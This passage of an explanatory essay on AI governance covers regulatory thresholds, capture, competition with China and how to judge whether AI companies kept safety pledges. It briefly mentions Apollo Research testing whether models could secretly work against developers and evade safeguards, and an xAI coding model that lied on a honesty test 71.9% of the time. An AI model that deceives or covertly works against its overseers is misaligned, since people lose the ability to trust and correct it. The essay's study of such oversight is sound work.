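If every developer had to wait, no company would gain an advantage by using its new model immediately, so each would feel less pressure to hurry. Some critics think this is still too little. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), safety experts say Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed permanently banning superintelligent AI. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes developers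 can build AI safely.

### Whether the largest companies would write the rules

David Sacks' complaint about regulatory capture rests partly on fixed costs. Suppose a rule required testing, reports and legal advice that cost any developer $40 million a year. A company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $200 million would spend 20%. The large company might support the rule because it would eliminate a competitor. Sacks also warned in March 2026 that a "patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes" could threaten innovation and America's lead, as quoted in WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

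Anthropic would exempt smaller companies. Its June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder. The company with $200 million in revenue would pay nothing unless it spent that much on research. The Great American AI Act uses the $500 million revenue threshold, which could miss a well-funded laboratory that doesn't yet sell much.

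Size thresholds answer much of the objection about cost, but they can leave a dangerous gap. A developer that earned $400 million and spent $900 million on research would be exempt under Anthropic's framework, even if its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A company about to pass $500 million in revenue would also face a sudden bill of 8% of that revenue in this example. Anthropic suggests reviewing the criteria every year and eventually basing them on capability, which would help close the gap. Lawmakers could soften the increase in costs by phasing in the costlier duties.

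Exempting small companies doesn't prevent the large ones from influencing the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could block it. Freedom Bunker reports that he fears incumbents would write the rules and then keep newcomers out. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) notes that Amodei wants officials to follow clear procedures when they block a model. Lawmakers could add published reasons, deadlines, a right of appeal, and limits on officials taking jobs with the companies they regulate.

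Companies can also use their influence to weaken a rule. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. According to aicentral, an earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days, and the White House shelved that draft after lobbying by Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

OpenAI's framework from that month gives another reason for caution. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework describes preemption of state law in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors that the rest of it depends on. If Congress adopted the most detailed parts first, companies would be free of state rules before the national ones worked.

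### Losing ground to foreign developers

American law can't force a developer in China to slow down unless that developer needs something from the United States. Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up. The strength of that argument depends on how much a given law would slow American companies.

In the invented example, the waiting period would reduce American developers' progress by 8% to 12.5%, or 1 to 1.5 months a year. If Chinese developers advanced at the speed the Americans would have reached without the wait, a six-month American lead would last four to six years. If research ran five times as fast and the wait were 90 days, the lead would last about 17 months. If American developers stopped completely, it would last six months.

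Amodei's reply is to combine restraint at home with tighter controls on China, so that American companies can go more slowly. InfoCom lists his proposals, which include blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres. He also wants better protection for model weights and trade secrets, and stricter measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the objection is manageable.

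These measures would have to work for several years, and they give China a reason to see the slowdown as an attempt to keep it behind. They also don't affect capable models whose weights are already public. Foreign developers that sell in regulated markets are easier to regulate, since the EU AI Act applies to companies that offer their models in Europe even if they are based elsewhere.

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents and further cooperation. Axios and Reuters reported in September that the two governments had also agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it wouldn't limit what either country's developers build.

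## Judging whether a commitment held

Regulators enforce few of the promises described so far, so evaluators, journalists, customers and sometimes courts have to judge whether companies kept them. These groups often disagree because they read different versions of a promise, or because they assume that a company that broke its word did so to keep up with a rival. They can avoid both problems by working out what the company promised, then what it did, and only then why it did it.

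### From the text to a verdict

The judge should use the text that was in force when the duty arose. Suppose Alder's framework requires tests before every release. Alder releases an untested model on 1 March and publishes a new framework without that requirement on 3 March. Alder broke its promise, but anyone who reads only the new framework will think it complied. Someone therefore has to keep the old versions. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI developers' safety policies, as Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

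The next step is to turn the text into a list of acts that an outsider could check. "Publish a safety framework by February" is already a single act with a date. A pledge to "protect children" could mean almost anything, so the judge should decide what would satisfy it before looking at what the company did. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the standard that gives the expected answer.

The judge can then look for evidence of each act and give each one its own verdict.

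| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what the text required, on time |
| Late | The company did it after the deadline |
| Reinterpreted | The company argues that the text didn't require the act, and reasonable readers disagree |
| Rewritten | The company removed or weakened the duty before it arose |
| Broken | The duty applied on any reasonable reading, and the company didn't do it |

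Some acts won't fit any of these verdicts. The judge should record an act as "not yet due" if its deadline is still ahead, and as "unproven" if the evidence isn't public. Treating every unproven act as a broken commitment is unfair to companies with good reasons for secrecy, but treating it as a kept one rewards companies for hiding things.

A verdict of "kept" also means little if the promise was easy. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework it wrote for California, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. The judge should therefore report both the verdict and how demanding each duty was.

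At least two people should judge separately whether each commitment held. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six arrangements for governing AI, including the developers' voluntary commitments, on a four-point scale from "strong" to "failing". Rost was the only rater, and he warns that another analyst could reasonably disagree on borderline cases.

### Asking whether competition was the cause

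A broken commitment is forced escalation only if the company would have kept it had its rivals held back. Three signs can suggest this, though each can mislead: the company cites its rivals, it changes its commitment after a rival's release, or several companies make similar changes.

A company may blame competition for a change it wanted anyway, or avoid mentioning rivals because its lawyers worry about antitrust claims. Anthropic was unusually open about competition when it dropped its pause promise. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". That is good evidence that competition mattered, but Anthropic might have dropped the promise even in a slower market, since it also doubted that it could meet its own security standard.

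A rival's release shortly before a company changes a commitment is only modest evidence that competition caused the change, because AI companies release models so often. If a company's rivals release 12 notable models a year at random times, there is about a 37% chance that at least one came out in the two weeks before any given date. At 24 releases a year, the chance is 60%. Suppose a judge starts with a 50% estimate that competition caused a change, and expects that a change caused by competition would come within two weeks after a rival's release 80% of the time. With 12 releases a year, finding such a release should raise the judge's estimate only to about 68%. The judge also needs to know when managers made the decision, which may be months before they announced it.

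Similar changes at several companies can have a common cause. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all added provisions about their rivals' safeguards between October 2024 and April 2025. Competition could explain this, but the companies may also have copied one another's wording or responded to a new American president, who took office in the middle of that period.

The judge should therefore compare competition with the other likely causes.

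| Possible cause | What the judge would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Competition | Internal papers discuss a rival, and the company keeps the safeguard where it has no close competitor |
| New knowledge | The company can produce the test results that changed its mind, and it tightens some rules as well as loosening others |
| Cost | The company drops the safeguard even where no rival is close |
| Politics | The change follows an election, an order or a lawsuit, and companies under other governments don't make it |

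Cost and competition are hard to separate as causes, since a company may be able to afford a safeguard only if its rivals pay for it too. One test is whether the company would have made the same change if every rival had faced the same cost. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety frameworks once these became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate lower returns. A prediction deserves more weight than an explanation offered afterwards, but this one would fit either cost or competition as the cause.

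Internal company documents are the best evidence, and lawsuits and official investigations can force companies to produce them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The newsletter AI Central reports that the Federal Trade Commission plans to compel executives at OpenAI and Anthropic to testify. The allegation isn't proof, but the documents and testimony might show whether managers were responding to a rival.

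### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed the first White House commitments in July 2023, eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights and pay outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study the risks to society, and use AI on major social problems. None of the eight commitments required a company to slow down.

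The commitments that companies signed in July and September 2023 differed in scope. The July promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the leaders could keep releasing new models that the promises didn't cover. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. It was also meant to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A company could now argue that California's law ended some of its promises, though that law doesn't cover matters such as rewards for reporting flaws.

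In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text of the eight commitments. They searched for information that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

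| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 | 53.3% |
| The seven that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| The eight that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |
| The six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74.4% |
| The ten others | 40.7% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers did better because their business practices already fitted the commitments. High and low scorers divide more clearly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, than by date of signing. Six of the seven early signers belonged to it, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average for the later group.

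These scores measure the public evidence that companies kept their promises, not the percentage of promises they kept. A company got a 0 if it hadn't published enough evidence, even if it had done the work, and only the commitment on public reporting required it to publish anything. This probably lowered scores most for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored 0%, because describing a security system can help a thief. The average for that commitment is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. Only the lower figure is possible, because none of the other five companies scored above 66.7%, so the average can't be higher than about 21%.

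Some of the credit was also generous. The commitment on labelling AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92.2%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum to share information because they belonged to a government consortium, but Wang and colleagues could credit only seven with a forum that actually shared information on risks.

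The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the combinations. Wang and colleagues call this substantial, but two people who answered yes at random about half the time would have agreed on about 50%. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic depends on a single indicator, so a different pair of scorers could easily have reversed it. The gap between the leading companies and Apple is much too large for scorer disagreement to explain.

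### The Seoul frameworks

In May 2024, companies at the AI Seoul Summit promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *AI leaders pledge responsible tech development* (2024) lists the sixteen original signers as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.

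In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR found twelve published frameworks. Two came from Magic and Nvidia, which weren't among the original sixteen companies, so METR's list included ten of the sixteen, or 63%. The six missing were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

METR's total counts frameworks that existed at the end of 2025, so it should not be reported as the number published on time. At least three companies were early, since METR was already comparing three frameworks in August 2024. xAI was late. It published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, and a more complete version six months after the deadline. If any document with the right title counted, the February draft would have fulfilled xAI's promise.

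Publishing a framework was the easiest part of the pledge to check. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also require companies to follow their frameworks, give safety work "sufficient resources" and be suitably open with outsiders, including governments. An outsider can't judge whether resources are sufficient without knowing what the company spends and what its safety staff asked for.

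### The accord of September 2026

The White House accord is a single page of 308 words, by AI Central's count. Its main provisions concern what companies "should" do, so a company could claim it agreed only to a description of good practice. But the signers also declared that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. That sentence is enough to treat the accord's four layers of control as promises.

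The original text set no deadlines. The signers agreed to some at their meeting with officials on 3 December, which CNA reported.

| Layer | What each company should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended access to other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
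| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess whether the controls and monitoring work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the process and receive the auditors' reports | "Will aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

In early December 2026, none of these duties was overdue. A company that misses the date for its board committee could later say it had only promised to aim for that date.

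The verdicts will also depend on what counts as an audit. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord doesn't set standards for the auditors' tests, name any auditors, impose penalties or put an agency in charge of checking. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it one minor system to examine, and claim to have complied.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy, and the White House's AI task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The officials have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report is due around the start of February 2027. The officials could use it to tell the public whether the signers met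 their dates, but the accord doesn't require this.

OpenAI has made visible progress on the external auditor. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors and said their work supported its commitments under the accord. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. As ITPro describes them, none of these projects focuses on biological or chemical threats, although the accord lists both.

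Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the same agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but fall short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged when he promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, and Altman gave no date, so it is fairer to call his promise "not yet kept" than "broken". Future pledges should include a date, because without one a company can remain in the first phase indefinitely.

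### Whether OpenAI's coding model needed more safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher, whose group made the complaint, argues that under the Preparedness Framework this classification required safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In its safety report, OpenAI announced that it was "activating associated safeguards", but conceded much later in the document that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

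OpenAI answered that the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and it didn't believe this model could. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler read the text and concluded it wasn't ambiguous.

"Reinterpreted" is the right verdict on this evidence, because the public could rely only on what OpenAI wrote, whatever the company meant by it. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. The same rule makes sense for a safety framework because its author can clarify the wording at any time.

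OpenAI's reading also means that a safeguard that depends on long-range autonomy might never become mandatory, because OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability. OpenAI has treated other models as having passed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. If it had done the same here, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

The dispute doesn't show that a rival caused the decision. The judge would need evidence that OpenAI was responding to a particular competitor, or that it would have added the safeguards with more time.

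### Whether Google had to test Deep Think again

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, Gemini 3's reasoning mode for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

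The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that their results supported the launch. The following week the company brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro and published separate safety documents for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, and that users therefore had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

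Her inference is plausible but unproven, and the verdict doesn't depend on it. The duty arises when performance increases, and a better way of using an old model can increase it a lot. A score 2.7 times as high is hard to call immaterial, even if some of the gain came from letting the model reason longer. Google's first answer therefore doesn't settle the matter.

Google's second answer might show that it kept its promise. The framework, as Gallagher quotes it, requires Google to evaluate the model, whereas the Midas Project asked about publication. Google kept this promise if the further evaluations covered the framework's dangerous abilities and it finished them before 12 February, but not if they were routine checks for offensive answers. Until Google shows what it tested and when, the verdict should be "unproven".

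A dispute over an xAI release shows how a numerical limit makes it easier to judge whether a commitment held. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the company from releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The score was clearly over the limit, so xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that such models may pose a greater risk of loss of control because they act more independently. The framework should have listed any exempt models in advance.

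None of these disputes went to an independent body that could decide what the text meant before the release. Rost's test for accountability, which he takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, requires that a company's conduct be visible, that the company have to justify it to a competent body, and that this body be able to impose consequences. Google can decline to answer a watchdog group's questions.

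Companies could fix this by naming an interpreter in the framework and promising to follow its ruling before release. Gallagher would go further and have someone other than the companies write the standards. She compares this to American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules that companies must follow and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also cites Dean Ball, who argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards in law, and she thinks he is probably right that they shouldn't write the technical standards. An interpreter could start work before anyone settles who should write the standards, because it would only decide what a company's existing commitments require.

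### Looking for uses of a competitor clause

A judge can also check whether a company has openly used a competitor clause. This should be easiest at OpenAI, whose clause requires a public notice, perhaps in a model's safety report or a new version of the framework. But OpenAI can reach the same result through its Safety Advisory Group without a notice.

A search for formal uses of these clauses would miss the best-known cases. In the disputes above, OpenAI, Google and xAI defended themselves by arguing about what their own rules covered, and their reported answers don't mention a rival's weaker safeguards. Anthropic did cite its rivals, but it rewrote its policy instead of using the escape clause. These companies found it easier to narrow or replace a promise than to claim an exemption that required proof about a competitor.

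### What would have happened without a pledge

Even a complete record of what companies did can't show what they would have done if they had promised nothing. Anthropic published its framework eight months before the Seoul summit, so the summit didn't cause it. AI Central argues that every signer of the White House accord already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, a company could comply fully with the accord without changing anything.

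A pledge can also look like a failure when it has done some good. Suppose Cedar tests its models for six weeks, and competition would have cut that to two, but a pledge keeps it at four. An outsider will see testing time fall by a third and conclude that the pledge didn't work, although Cedar tests for twice as long as it would have without the pledge.

Comparing companies that signed with similar ones that didn't can help, as it did in research on the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The White House accord offers a small comparison group. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. Suppose four of the six signers hire a new outside auditor by the deadline, and one of these two companies does too. The rates would be 67% and 50%,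 but a different decision by one company could reverse the order.

The two groups also face some of the same outside pressures. Crowell & Moring note that Illinois now requires safety audits and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. The summer's break-ins gave every developer a reason to want outside checks. If these pressures lead Microsoft to hire an auditor, they might have led OpenAI to hire one even without the accord.

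Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done six months after making a commitment, and whether they would have done it anyway. Companies have a reason to exaggerate the effect of their promises. A drafter can make this harder by requiring each signer to list its existing tests, staff and safeguards on the day it signs. OpenAI, for example, could then claim credit only for tests that weren't on its list.
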